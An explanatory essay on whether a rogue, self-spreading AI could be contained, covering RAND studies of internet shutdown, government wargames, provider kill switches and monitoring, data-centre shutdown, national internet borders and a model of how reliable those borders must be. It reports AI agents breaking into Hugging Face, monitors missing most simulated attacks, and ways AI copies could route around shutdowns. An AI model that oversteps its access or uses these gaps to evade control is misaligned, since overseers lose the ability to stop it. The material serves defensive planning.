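*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, from the American think tank RAND, puts forward the much more ambitious hypothesis that practical safeguards could protect critical infrastructure from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The safeguards would be designed for an AI that is already loose, and would stop it when it tries to do harm.

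The argument relies on barriers that intelligence alone may not overcome, such as air gaps and Faraday cages, which are metal enclosures that block radio signals. Other proposed barriers are limits on how much data a connection can carry, and strong encryption. A common type of encryption key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. A machine that tested a billion billion keys every second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. A superintelligence would do no better unless it found a flaw in the encryption method, stole the key or persuaded someone to hand it over.

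To deal with persuasion, the researchers would require several people to act together to bypass a safeguard. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading each of three guards, and the guards decided independently, its chance of persuading all three would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But if one forged order from a superior would convince all three, their decisions would not be independent. The chance would go back up to 10%, and adding a fourth guard would not reduce it.

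These barriers have a mixed record against human attackers. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, reached equipment with no internet connection, probably on a portable drive. A Faraday cage has a door that someone can open. A narrow connection can still carry a password or a short instruction. These weaknesses make it hard to believe that existing safeguards would stop an attacker of unlimited intelligence. But human attackers needed planning, money or inside help to get past the barriers, so the barriers did slow them down.

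Operators would also have to keep rechecking their safeguards as AI improved, and securing a country's infrastructure could take years. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within months, most of this work would come too late. A great many things would need protection, including weapons, laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, chemical plants, food and water supplies, and a growing number of vehicles that accept commands over a network. Securing all of them might still not stop an AI that invented a new kind of weapon.

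Even so, hardening protects a target no matter who released the AI, which no box around an AI can do. A hardened power station can resist an AI that escaped from a careless company, one sent by a hostile government, or an open-weight model used by criminals. Partial success would also be useful, since the first AI to get loose may be far short of superintelligent. RAND's hypothesis is unproven, and its strongest form is probably too optimistic, but protecting the most dangerous targets is worth the effort even if the hypothesis is wrong.

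### Disconnecting the power station instead

Governments could also isolate the most important targets from the internet, whether or not they also isolate the AI. Security agencies already recommend a mild version of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's NCSC advises organisations to remove internet access from systems that do not need it, and to take old systems offline if nobody can update or monitor them properly. *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, from New Zealand's NCSC, recommends reducing exposure, especially for old systems, administrators' login pages and operational technology.

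The agencies have human attackers with AI tools in mind, but disconnection would obstruct a rogue AI in the same way. The incentive problem that slows repairs to routing also affects disconnection less, because a water company that takes its pumps offline protects them whatever other companies do.

Total separation is awkward because managers need to know what is happening inside a plant. A one-way data link, also called a data diode, solves part of the problem. In a typical design, an optical fibre has a light source only at the plant's end and a receiver only at the office's end. Readings can leave the plant, but no outside attacker, including a superintelligence, can send anything back along the fibre, whatever software it controls.

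This protection makes the plant less convenient to run and adds labour. The receiving computer cannot confirm that a reading arrived, so the sender has to repeat data or accept gaps. Engineers cannot restart a pump from headquarters, so someone has to drive to the site. Suppliers cannot install updates remotely, so staff must carry them in by hand, which brings back the risk that Stuxnet exploited. If staff update less often to save money, known flaws accumulate inside the plant, and an intruder who gets in will find them.

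Water is probably the easiest of the essential services to disconnect, since a treatment plant can run under local control for long periods. An electricity grid is harder, because operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, which means sending instructions as well as receiving readings. They can use private lines, but then they have to build and guard a second network, and it would not cover the solar panels, car chargers and heating systems that households connect to manufacturers over the ordinary internet. An attacker who controlled enough of these devices could disturb the grid without entering a control room.

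Payments would be harder still. For a card payment, a shop normally has to send a request to a bank and wait for an answer, so a one-way link cannot carry it. Banks could move these messages onto a separate network, but every shop would need a terminal on it, and phone apps and online shops would not work. Some cards can make small payments without contacting the bank, which would keep basic trade going during an emergency, though the bank would learn only later whether the customer had the money.

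## Whether the world's whole network could be shut against an AI

Disconnecting power stations and water plants would protect some of the most dangerous targets, but a loose AI could still use the rest of the internet. If the whole planet's network were the box, nearly everything that the box should protect would be inside it with the AI. Even a farmer who has never gone online needs fuel, medicine and money that move through connected systems.

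A planet-sized box would also have no operator outside it. Testers can keep the secure logs and do the clean resets that Babcock and colleagues called for only because they are outside the box. Investigators looking for a rogue AI on the internet would have to use devices on the same network, and they could not be sure the AI had not altered the records. Nobody could reset the world either. A company can restore its own files from a backup, but restoring data can't undo a death, and there is no backup of every bank balance, medical record and business deal at a single moment.

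If the network cannot contain an AI, governments might try to switch it off. A shutdown would make it much harder for copies of the AI to spread to new machines or coordinate with each other. Vox suggested that stopping a rogue AI might require "killing the internet, or large parts of it", since models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at RAND, complained to Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

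Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined what it would take to shut down the global internet through routing, the domain name system or the physical links. He considered only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out quickly by itself. In his scenario, the AI has spread across the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Only such a threat would justify a shutdown, which would disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control, military operations and the control systems of factories and utilities.

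### Withdrawing the routes

Networks would lose contact with each other if enough of them withdrew their BGP announcements. Vermeer starts with the Tier 1 providers, the largest backbone companies, which exchange traffic with each other for free and can reach the entire internet that way. If they all withdrew their routes at nearly the same time, he expects almost the whole internet would become unreachable.

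To arrange this, a government would need to control nearly all of these companies at once. There is no official list of them, although rankings by number of customers give a good idea of who they are. Vermeer thinks most are probably outside the United States. The US government might be able to compel the American ones, but that could merely cut the United States off while the rest of the world stayed connected.

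Even if every company obeyed, the shutdown might not last. Operators watch for sudden losses of routes, which normally mean a fault or an attack, and some of their systems automatically restore earlier settings or filter out the change. Those systems would start to undo a deliberate shutdown as they would an accidental one.

Another way to shut the network might be through the cryptographic certificates behind secure routing, which depend on just five regional address registries. Whoever controlled the registries could in principle make other networks reject a provider's routes. But this would work only on networks that use BGPsec, and very few do. Vermeer cites a 2022 survey of members of a routing-security programme, in which only 15% had even reviewed or tested an early version of it. This slow adoption leaves routing open to false announcements, and it also means that governments cannot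 use BGPsec to shut the network.

Simpler records, which list only the network allowed to announce a block of addresses, are much more common. APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) found valid records for about 705,000 of the 1.06 million routes in the table on 20 June 2026. Another 352,000 routes were in the table without a record, so a registry would not normally cut a network off by deleting its record.

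Vermeer adds in a footnote that all of the approximately 200,000 autonomous systems would have to withdraw their routes to make the entire internet unreachable. That count is much too high. The June 2026 table contained 78,756 autonomous systems. The ISP Column (2025), which publishes routing measurements, counted 83,739 on an ordinary day in May 2025, with the newer IPv6 addresses included. Registries have assigned more autonomous system numbers than networks use, but even the assigned total is only about 122,000, according to the *Internet Number Resource Status Report* (2026) from the NRO, the joint body of the five registries.

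The lower count makes the task smaller but still unmanageable, because no government can give orders to all 80,000 networks. Thousands of them carry traffic for others, so some could route traffic around a backbone that had been shut down. Vermeer thinks a highly capable AI might set up such routes itself, through smaller networks and machines that it controlled.

The backbone also matters less than it used to. APNIC reports that large content and cloud companies increasingly connect their own networks directly to the providers that serve homes and offices, so much of what people use no longer depends on a backbone company. Withdrawing the backbone routes would probably harm small and remote networks most, while many direct connections to the big cloud companies would keep working. Those companies' data centres hold many of the accelerators a large model needs.

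### Turning off the name system

Shutting down DNS would involve far fewer organisations. Nine of the twelve root server operators are headquartered in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all American allies. Vermeer suggests that this might be the easier option.

Shutting down the root servers would still be difficult. Their operators run nearly 2,000 copies of the thirteen servers around the world, and a shutdown would have to reach all of them quickly. The operators have promised to serve every user, so a government could not count on their agreement and might have to take control of them.

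Lookups would continue for a while because resolvers store answers and some network administrators keep copies of the root file. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after a day. An AI could do a lot in that time. Palisade's test model spread to four countries within hours, though only through deliberately weakened computers.

If domain names stopped working, people would suffer more than the AI, because hardly anyone knows their bank's numerical address, while an AI could store the addresses of its copies. At four bytes each, 100,000 IPv4 addresses take up 400 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Vermeer calls DNS "a solution to a human problem" and doubts that losing it would stop a capable AI.

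### Cutting the physical links

Neither of these shutdowns would disconnect any cables, so Vermeer also considered disconnecting the equipment itself. Submarine cables reportedly carry over 99% of internet traffic between continents, and more than 600 are in use or planned. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, counts more than 1,500 active exchange points. PeeringDB, a database of how networks connect, lists more than 1,000 with at least two networks. Vermeer concludes that nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to matter.

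Closing only the busiest exchange points would be more practical. A few, including those in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and northern Virginia, carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. By one estimate, 50 to 70% of all internet traffic passed through data centres in a single Virginia county in 2016, though that figure is now a decade old. Vermeer thinks closing the top 10 to 20 exchange points and disabling important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

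The traffic could then move to other paths. Large companies have private links, including submarine cables, that bypass the public exchange points, and satellites provide another route. Closing every exchange point would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous international agreement. Vermeer expects that even then, global traffic would slow but not stop.

Slower links would hinder some of an AI's activities much more than others. At 20 megabits a second, a trillion-parameter model takes days to send and a 27-gigabyte model takes three hours, but a thousand-word message of about 6,000 bytes takes less than three milliseconds. Cutting cables could therefore keep an AI from sending large weights to another continent, but copies already there could still coordinate. They could also keep spreading within each country, where most links would still work at full speed.

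Vermeer says that a more robust physical shutdown would require significantly changing the internet's infrastructure so that operators could disconnect it promptly. The ability to do this would also be dangerous. A hostile state could use it to cripple other countries, a government could use it to silence its critics, and an AI that gained control of it could cut off the people hunting it.

### What would happen after a successful shutdown

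None of the three methods would remove an AI from the machines it already occupied. Vermeer stresses that people would have to do that separately and organise the work without the internet.

In the earlier example, the AI's population doubled every 2.8 weeks. If a shutdown reduced the new copies that each copy makes from 0.5 to 0.1 a week, and removals continued at 0.25 per copy, the population would halve about every 4.6 weeks. But defenders use the internet too. Software companies use it to send updates, internet providers to warn customers, and security teams to share findings. If the shutdown also reduced removals to 0.05 a week, the population would keep growing, doubling about every 14 weeks. These rates are illustrative, but a shutdown could fail in this way even if it blocked most of the copying.

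The authorities would also have to decide when to reconnect the network. A single copy of the AI surviving on a forgotten server could start spreading again, so they would have to search an enormous number of machines first or accept the risk of another outbreak. Businesses that could not take payments or order supplies would press for an early end to the shutdown.

Vermeer's other two options are more extreme. Nuclear explosions in space could produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area, but covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings might shield the computers inside, and other nuclear powers could mistake the operation for a first strike, so he doubts this is viable. He thinks counter-AI is somewhat more likely to work. These programs would compete with the rogue AI for computing power or find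 and delete it. But he considers them highly speculative, and a program strong enough to win might itself be hard to control.

He concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has spread around the world. He argues that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because one country acting alone at short notice would probably achieve too little. He also considers preventing such a crisis essential, since there may be no effective remedy.

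His pessimism applies to fast, global measures by a single country. He deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to data centres, and he thinks advance planning could make rapid local and national responses possible. The study is also preliminary, and he ran no tests. Much depends on whether an AI could find its way around a broken network, and his doubts about this are based on reasoning alone.

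### Rehearsing the decision

RAND has also used role-play to explore the decisions a government would face. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. Vermeer was one of the four researchers, so the exercises are not independent of his study. In each, 11 to 14 people played senior members of the US National Security Council, which advises the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

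The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks, but nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents. The agents had spread around the world, were taking over factories and had no known motive.

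The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, but waiting for proof could also be dangerous. If an AI's copies doubled every day, there would be 128 times as many after the week between the two halves of the exercise.

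All four groups questioned whether the United States could shut down vehicles, robots and industrial control systems on a wide scale. They wanted to turn off the riskiest systems first but did not know which those were, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors. The government would also need help from the companies that make and run the systems, some of them foreign. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, which might still work if an AI had taken over the software. Two groups discussed the security and civil-rights problems of putting shutdown switches in so many products.

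After the AI's role became clear, players in one group pointed out that it had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they would need another trustworthy way to coordinate their response. Players in every group thought cooperation with China would be vital, and Smith and colleagues list a pre-arranged back channel to Beijing among the capabilities they wanted. The players also considered ways to attack the AI, from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic weapons.

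The exercises cannot show whether a shutdown would work, because RAND wrote the scenario and decided how far the AI had spread. They are better evidence of how prepared the government was. The players wanted a plan for identifying compromised systems and shutting them down, and indicated that the United States had neither developed one nor built the means to carry it out. They also found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

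### Stopping the AI at its provider or data centre

A company that runs an AI on its own servers can stop it without shutting down the internet. OpenAI changed its procedures after some of its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a monitoring AI now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

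OpenAI says that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made that judgement already knowing what the agents had done. In the longer term, it wants software to shut agents down automatically in severe cases, which would save time but could interrupt legitimate work if the monitor made a mistake.

A shutdown procedure is useful only if someone notices the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks over ten trials. The monitoring never caught 20 of them and caught only eight in all ten trials. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

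Businesses that use AI agents can also cut them off. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that an agent needs to reach other systems. An operator can stop one request, one agent or an entire company account. The company says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But an AI that had copied itself to an outside machine and obtained other credentials would no longer need the ones the business could block.

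Open-weight models have no central provider that can switch off every copy, so the next party that could act is the owner of the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, proposed that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid licence. An authority could then stop an AI by refusing to renew the licences for the chips running it. According to Axios, versions of this technology exist, but manufacturers would have to harden them against tampering. Countries with access to the chips would also need to agree that every advanced chip should have the mechanism, and an AI could still use any chips that lacked it.

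Cutting off a data centre is simpler. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge that shutting down an AI would be relatively straightforward technically if it had stayed in data centres. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. Vermeer also mentions cutting power to a group of data centres or a region as an alternative to an electromagnetic pulse. Large data centres have backup batteries and generators, so cutting grid power would not stop them immediately. The authorities would need the operator's help or would have to send people in. Other customers with machines in the same building would also lose their service.

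The authorities would first have to find where the AI was running. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing it by its internet address, perhaps with help from tools that recognise AI-written text. They warn that finding an AI could be effectively impossible if many copies were running on household computers or a botnet. Preparation would make the search easier, and they see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments of AI chips, inspecting data centres or imposing controls inside them. They judge that chips that can reliably report their own location are much further off, with no working prototype yet.

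Shutting down data centres could make an AI much less capable even if some copies survived on household devices, which have very little computing power. Those copies might be very hard to eliminate. Shutting down data centres will become less effective if developers keep making small models more capable.

It is unclear whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread widely across personal computers. Barnett and colleagues list switching off parts of the electricity grid, electromagnetic weapons and cyber weapons as subjects for further research, but all three could seriously harm the people they were meant to protect. Other measures on their list would slow the AI down. Cloud companies, online financial services and freelance platforms could check that their customers are human, and governments could urge the public not to cooperate with the AI. The list also includes circuit breakers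 for stock markets, power grids and supply chains. Many stock exchanges already suspend trading when prices fall too fast, and such safeguards can limit the damage before anyone knows an AI caused it.

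## National sub-internets and how well they stop traffic

No country alone can shut down the global internet, but a government can order the operators on its own territory to close their links abroad. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have all built networks that can run without some or all of those links. They did so mainly to control what their citizens read and write, not to contain an AI, but their experience is still the best evidence of how much traffic a country can stop at its border and what it loses by doing so.

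### How a state separates its network

A government that wants to control internet traffic across its border first reduces the number of places where it can cross. According to *One, Two, or Two Hundred Internets?* (Kohler, 2022), a report from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, all of China's international connections pass through three exchange points, in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, which the government monitors. Hong Kong alone has ten exchange points. In Iran, a state-owned company carries most international traffic, and a research institute runs a second gateway, mainly for universities.

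The government also needs power over routing. Russia's "sovereign internet" law of 2019 requires exchange points to disconnect providers that break the rules and forbids providers to connect at exchange points that are not on an official register. If the authorities see a threat, the regulator Roskomnadzor can change routes and give operators binding orders, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Russia tightens control over the internet*. Kohler notes that if every state imposed a single routing policy on its territory, only about 200 policies would remain worldwide.

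National name servers keep domestic websites reachable when the DNS root servers abroad are not. They also let the government decide which names work. Since 2021, Russian providers have had to use root servers under Roskomnadzor's control. A national sub-internet also needs a domestic source of certificates. In 2022 several Western companies stopped issuing them to Russian websites, and the Russian government began issuing its own. Foreign browsers do not trust these, so users have to approve them manually or switch to a Russian browser.

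Filters then check the traffic that still crosses the border. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes how Iran's filters work. When someone looks up a banned domain name, the filter replies with an address inside Iran that leads to a page announcing the block. It also searches unencrypted web requests for banned words. It can't read an encrypted page, but it can usually read the site's name in the connection's opening message, and it breaks the connection if that site is banned. The filter acts on traffic in both directions, though some Iranian networks seem to be partly exempt.

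Many people get round such filters with a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel to a server abroad that hides where the traffic is going. Governments respond by blocking VPNs, or by switching from a blocklist, which lets through everything that hasn't been banned, to an allow-list (also called a whitelist), which lets through only what has been approved.

An allow-list would paralyse a country that relied on foreign services, so governments promote domestic ones. *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025), a study by the Polish research institute OSW, reports that Russia slowed YouTube from September 2024 and that YouTube's traffic in the country had dropped by 80% by the following February. The Russian social network VKontakte reached 92 million monthly users in the same period.

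### China and North Korea

China constantly filters internet traffic at its border but rarely cuts it off. Google, Facebook and many foreign news sites do not load, while domestic search, messaging and payment services work well. Trade continues, and many people use VPNs. The harm is hard to measure because it is mostly slow foreign connections and business that never takes place.

The authorities have shown they can go further. After deadly riots in July 2009, they cut Xinjiang off from the wider internet for about ten months. More than 20 million people could open little except local websites, and some travelled to neighbouring Gansu to get online. On 20 August 2025, the national filter broke encrypted web connections with the rest of the world for 74 minutes. Some other kinds of traffic still got through, and outside researchers could not tell whether the interruption was a test or a mistake.

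North Korea comes closest to a national air gap. Ordinary users can reach only a domestic intranet called Kwangmyong. A small number of officials, researchers and foreigners can use the global internet, through links to China and, since 2017, Russia. The country has only 1,024 public IP addresses of its own, fewer than many universities have.

Even this narrow opening, together with North Korean teams working abroad, has been enough for major attacks. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The state blocks its citizens from the global internet but keeps a connection for its own hackers. Nobody can measure the economic cost of this separation by comparing the economy before and after, because most North Koreans never had internet access.

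### Russia's tests and regional shutdowns

On the night of 4–5 July 2023, Russia tested a complete disconnection from foreign networks to see whether its own would stay stable. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, was judging its own work when it called the test a success. Human Rights Watch has linked Russia's filtering technology to failed bank transactions and to trouble reaching state websites and taxi apps.

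An attempt to isolate Russia from outside achieved less. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Lumen and Cogent, two of the largest backbone companies, announced that they would stop carrying traffic to and from Russia. The London Internet Exchange disconnected two big Russian providers. Kohler found that these measures had little effect on Russia's connections. Much of the traffic passed through one more intermediary, and both providers were still connected at an exchange in Frankfurt. Foreign governments would face the same difficulty in quarantining a country whose operators did not cooperate.

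Since June 2025 the Russian authorities have often shut down mobile internet in particular regions, leaving only approved sites available. Wired connections usually stay on. A VPN provider counted 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026, according to *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026). *In Buryatia, mobile internet will be blocked* (UA.News) reports that another monitoring project finds mobile blocking in 60 to 70 regions every day, so the two are clearly counting different things.

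In March 2026, mobile internet in central Moscow was down for more than two weeks, and business losses were estimated at up to 1 billion rubles a day, according to UNN's *Due to Putin's summit with foreign leaders in Moscow*. The authorities announced another cut there for 27–29 October, during two international meetings, but promised that phone calls, home internet and Wi-Fi would keep working.

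The allow-list can also let banned material through, because a site's owners and users can add it after the site is approved. Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) describes a campaign against approved sites that carried banned material, including advertisements for VPNs.

A full and lasting disconnection would be much harder. According to a memo from ACF, the opposition group Alexei Navalny founded, Russia filters traffic with centrally controlled equipment inside most of its providers, instead of relying on a single choke point as China does. Data travelling between two Russian cities may also pass through another country, so Leonid Konik, a telecoms analyst quoted in UA.News' *Russia is preparing to impose restrictions on international internet traffic*, thinks it is extremely difficult to separate foreign from domestic traffic as it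 flows. OSW considered a fully effective blackout unlikely, and Re:Russia, which analyses Russian politics, thought a fully sovereign network was still "some way off".

### Iran's shutdowns

Iran has gone furthest in practice, and its methods have changed. In November 2019, its operators withdrew BGP routes for about six days. In September 2022, they switched off mobile internet at night, for a total of roughly 100 hours, but left fixed lines running to limit the economic damage. During the war with Israel in June 2025, they left the routes in place and filtered traffic at the gateways. International traffic fell by about 90%, though millions of people kept some access.

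Iran's government used filtering again on 8 January 2026, as protests spread. Traffic began to fall steeply at 16:30 Universal Time and had almost stopped by 18:45. Aceto and colleagues found that about 98% of the country's IPv4 address space stayed in the global routing table throughout, so anyone who looked only at BGP data would have thought Iran was still connected. Around 3% of the usual responses to test signals from outside the country still came back. These may have been measurement errors, or may have come from connections that the state had kept open for itself.

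At first the authorities also cut much of the National Information Network, the domestic network meant to replace the internet in a crisis. It had largely worked until that day, according to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026). From 26 January the authorities restored some foreign services through an allow-list that included Google, ChatGPT and the programming site GitHub, but traffic returned to only about a quarter of its earlier level.

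After the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, Iran closed its internet border again, for 88 days. Connectivity fell to about 1% of its pre-war level, according to VOA's *Iran government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country*. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) reports that the domestic network stayed active. SBS (2026) called that network a slow intranet with a few basic services.

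Some traffic still got through. *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026), by the digital-rights group ASL19, traces networks of approved accounts that kept posting steadily on X. Other Iranians bought access on the black market, where prices reached $20 a gigabyte, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026). The average salary was $200 to $300 a month.

Iran's communications minister put the cost of the January shutdown at 35.7 million dollars a day, according to the encyclopedia article *2026 Internet blackout in Iran*. At that rate, the 88-day shutdown would have cost about 3.1 billion dollars. The minister also warned that the average online business could survive a shutdown for only about 20 days, according to IntelliNews' *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown*.

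Internet access in Iran came back slowly. In late May, connectivity (how many devices can get online) reached about 86% of its earlier level, but traffic (how much data they move) reached only about 40%, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). The government later admitted that it still slowed connections at times.

Iranian officials have openly acknowledged the limits of internet shutdowns. First Vice-President Mohammad Reza Aref declared them a failure, partly because VPNs had undermined them, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Iranischer Vizepräsident erklärt Internetsperren für gescheitert*. He compared them to closing a whole motorway because one driver had broken the rules. A deputy communications minister worried about Starlink, which connects users by satellite and so bypasses the gateways. *Iran Digital Pulse, September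 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that he said on 30 September that the state would have to cut the electricity instead if Starlink spread widely.

### One internet, two or two hundred

Kohler's title refers to three possible futures. The internet could remain global, split into Chinese-led and American-led halves, or break up into many national segments. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, thought in 2018 that a split in two was most likely. Eugene Kaspersky, who runs a Russian security company, had predicted fragmentation in 2013.

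Kohler thinks a complete technical break is unlikely. A network becomes more useful as more people join it, so a newcomer gains more by connecting to the existing internet than by staying apart. Only the largest network might profit from shutting others out. In the early twentieth century the British company Marconi, which dominated ship radio, refused to exchange messages with radio sets made by its German rival Telefunken. China is in Telefunken's position, with the smaller network, so an incompatible Chinese internet would mostly hurt China.

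National control over a shared internet is much more plausible. Kohler points out that governments controlled telephone and telegraph networks for most of their history, which makes the open internet of the past thirty years the exception. By 2022, Russia's network had become more isolated at every level but remained compatible with other countries' networks. Russia had not persuaded a group of other countries to set up national name systems too.

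Developments up to late 2026 fit this view. Internet freedom declined worldwide for the sixteenth consecutive year, according to the Freedom House survey cited in VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%*. Russia's draft budget sets aside nearly 60 billion rubles for filtering in 2027–2029, and the country's digital ministry is considering limiting how much foreign data people may use. Iranian lawmakers have received a draft bill to tighten censorship, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*. But Jamestown's *Russian Directive Expands Internet Control* reports that members of the Russian parliament have denied any plan to leave the global internet.

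So far there is still one internet, but more governments can disconnect from it temporarily. An AI that escaped on an ordinary day could therefore cross most national borders online, and even the countries best able to block its traffic would first have to decide to do so.

### Filters built for people

Iran's border stopped about 99% of normal connectivity, which was devastating for people who wanted to work, study or call relatives. An AI could still do a great deal with the remaining 1%. At the black-market price of 20 dollars a gigabyte, bringing in a 27-gigabyte model would cost 540 dollars, and a thousand-word message would cost about a hundredth of a cent. If someone inside the country had already downloaded an open-weight model, the AI would need to send only the message.

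Bad connections also hinder programs less than people. In the first days of January 2026, before the full shutdown, Iranian web traffic that looked human fell to about 35% of its recent peak, and the share from automated programs rose. Aceto and colleagues attribute this to unreliable connections, which frustrate people but affect software less. Slowing a network down is one of the cheapest forms of censorship, but it would probably do little to stop an AI that can tolerate delays.

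The links that governments leave open are a more serious weakness. Banks, exporters and ministries need foreign connections, so their computers connect to networks on both sides of the border. An AI that took over one of these computers could use its approved connection. Cloud services create a similar problem. While ChatGPT was on Iran's allow-list, people in a largely closed country could still use a model running on computers abroad.

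How quickly a country can stop its traffic also matters. On 8 January, Iran needed more than two hours after its government had made the decision, even with only two gateways and years of practice. Palisade's test model spread to four countries in little more time, though the computers it faced had been weakened. A democracy with many independent providers and no filters ready at the border would probably take much longer than Iran.

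The border also does not protect the people inside it, about 90 million in Iran, from an AI on the domestic network. The government could cut that network too, as it did in January, but this would disconnect hospitals and banks as well as the AI.

### How reliable the borders would have to be

Suppose the world has n national networks and an AI gets loose in one of them. It tries to enter all of the others, and each border stops it with probability w. The average number of other networks it reaches from the first is then

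R = (n − 1)(1 − w)

From each new network the AI tries again. If R is below 1, each wave of crossings is on average smaller than the last, and the spread tends to die out. If R is above 1, it can grow until it has reached a large share of the world. Setting R = 1 and solving for w gives the threshold:

w = 1 − 1/(n − 1)

For 10 networks, the borders must hold with a probability above 1 − 1/9, or 0.889. For 200 networks, roughly one per country, the figure is 1 − 1/199, or 0.995. With only two networks, the formula gives zero because the AI has no third network to move on to, but half the world is already affected from the start.

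The table shows what would happen if each border had a 95% chance of holding and all the networks were the same size. The last column includes the network where the AI began.

| Number of networks | Threshold for w | Average share of networks affected at w = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.889 | 17% |
| 200 | 0.995 | almost 100% |

Smaller compartments reduce the damage only if the borders between them are reliable enough. With 200 networks, if each border had a 99.8% chance of holding, the AI would reach fewer than two networks on average, including the first. If that chance were 99%, the AI would have about an 80% chance of spreading widely, in which case it would reach about 160 networks.

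Nobody has measured w for an AI. Iran's 99% cut in connectivity shows how much traffic stopped, not how likely a determined intruder was to get through. The border also has to withstand every attempt. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, the border survives 100 attempts about 90% of the time and 1,000 attempts about 37% of the time, both far below 0.995.

The calculation assumes the borders fail independently. If many countries bought the same filtering equipment, one flaw could open all their borders at once. A one-in-twenty chance of such a flaw would mean at least a one-in-twenty chance of losing most of those networks, however well each border performed otherwise.

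It also assumes that every network is connected to every other. If an AI could try only 20 others from each network, the threshold would fall to 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. The lower threshold would help small, remote countries most. The United States and Germany have links to far more places, so an AI that reached either one could try many more borders.

Reliability may also change during an outbreak. Most borders are open today, so w would be close to zero until governments reacted. Some governments could then raise it sharply, as Iran has shown. Removing the AI from a network would also help, because it could no longer attack other networks from there. The threshold is therefore most useful as a test of proposals. Anyone proposing 200 national compartments has to explain how nearly all of them could close their borders in time and keep them more than 99% reliable.

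### What partition could still achieve

A border that eventually fails can still delay an AI. Suppose an AI in one network needs 1,000 days on average to get through the border of any other, but tries all the borders at once. With 200 networks, the first crossing would come after about five days (1,000 divided by 199). Each network it entered would give it another place to attack from, so it would be in half the world's networks after about a month. With ten networks, the first crossing would take about 111 days, and it would take nearly nine months to reach half of them.

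A month would be valuable, since the quarantine that cleared most Mirai infections took only two weeks. Countries that the AI had not yet reached could repair the flaws it was using, disconnect their most dangerous equipment and study what had happened elsewhere. They could also find out whether the alarm was genuine.

Domestic services make it easier to use that time. A country whose payments and name servers depend on computers abroad cannot close its border without stopping much of its own economy. A country with working substitutes can close earlier and stay closed for longer, but the cut is still costly. At Iran's losses of 35.7 million dollars a day, a three-day precaution would cost more than 100 million dollars, and richer countries with larger online economies would probably lose far more. After closing its border for a false alarm, a government might well hesitate to do so again.

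Cutting a country off for a long time would gradually weaken the defences inside it, because devices would miss updates. An expert quoted by UA.News pointed out that Russians update Android and iOS phones over foreign connections. Governments could let updates through, but every exception gives an attacker another route to try.

The power to close a border is also hard to reserve for emergencies. In Buryatia, a Russian region about 4,500 kilometres from Ukraine, the authorities plan to restrict mobile internet until the end of the war, citing the danger of drone attacks, but the region has announced no drone alerts since the full-scale invasion began.

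## How a disconnected test box works and what limits it

A company that disconnects its own test facility interrupts nobody else's work, so it can keep the facility disconnected all the time instead of waiting for an emergency. But to learn from its tests, the company has to let tasks and tools in and results out. Every layer of the box therefore needs openings, and an AI that escapes may well use one of these intentional openings.

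### The layers of a box

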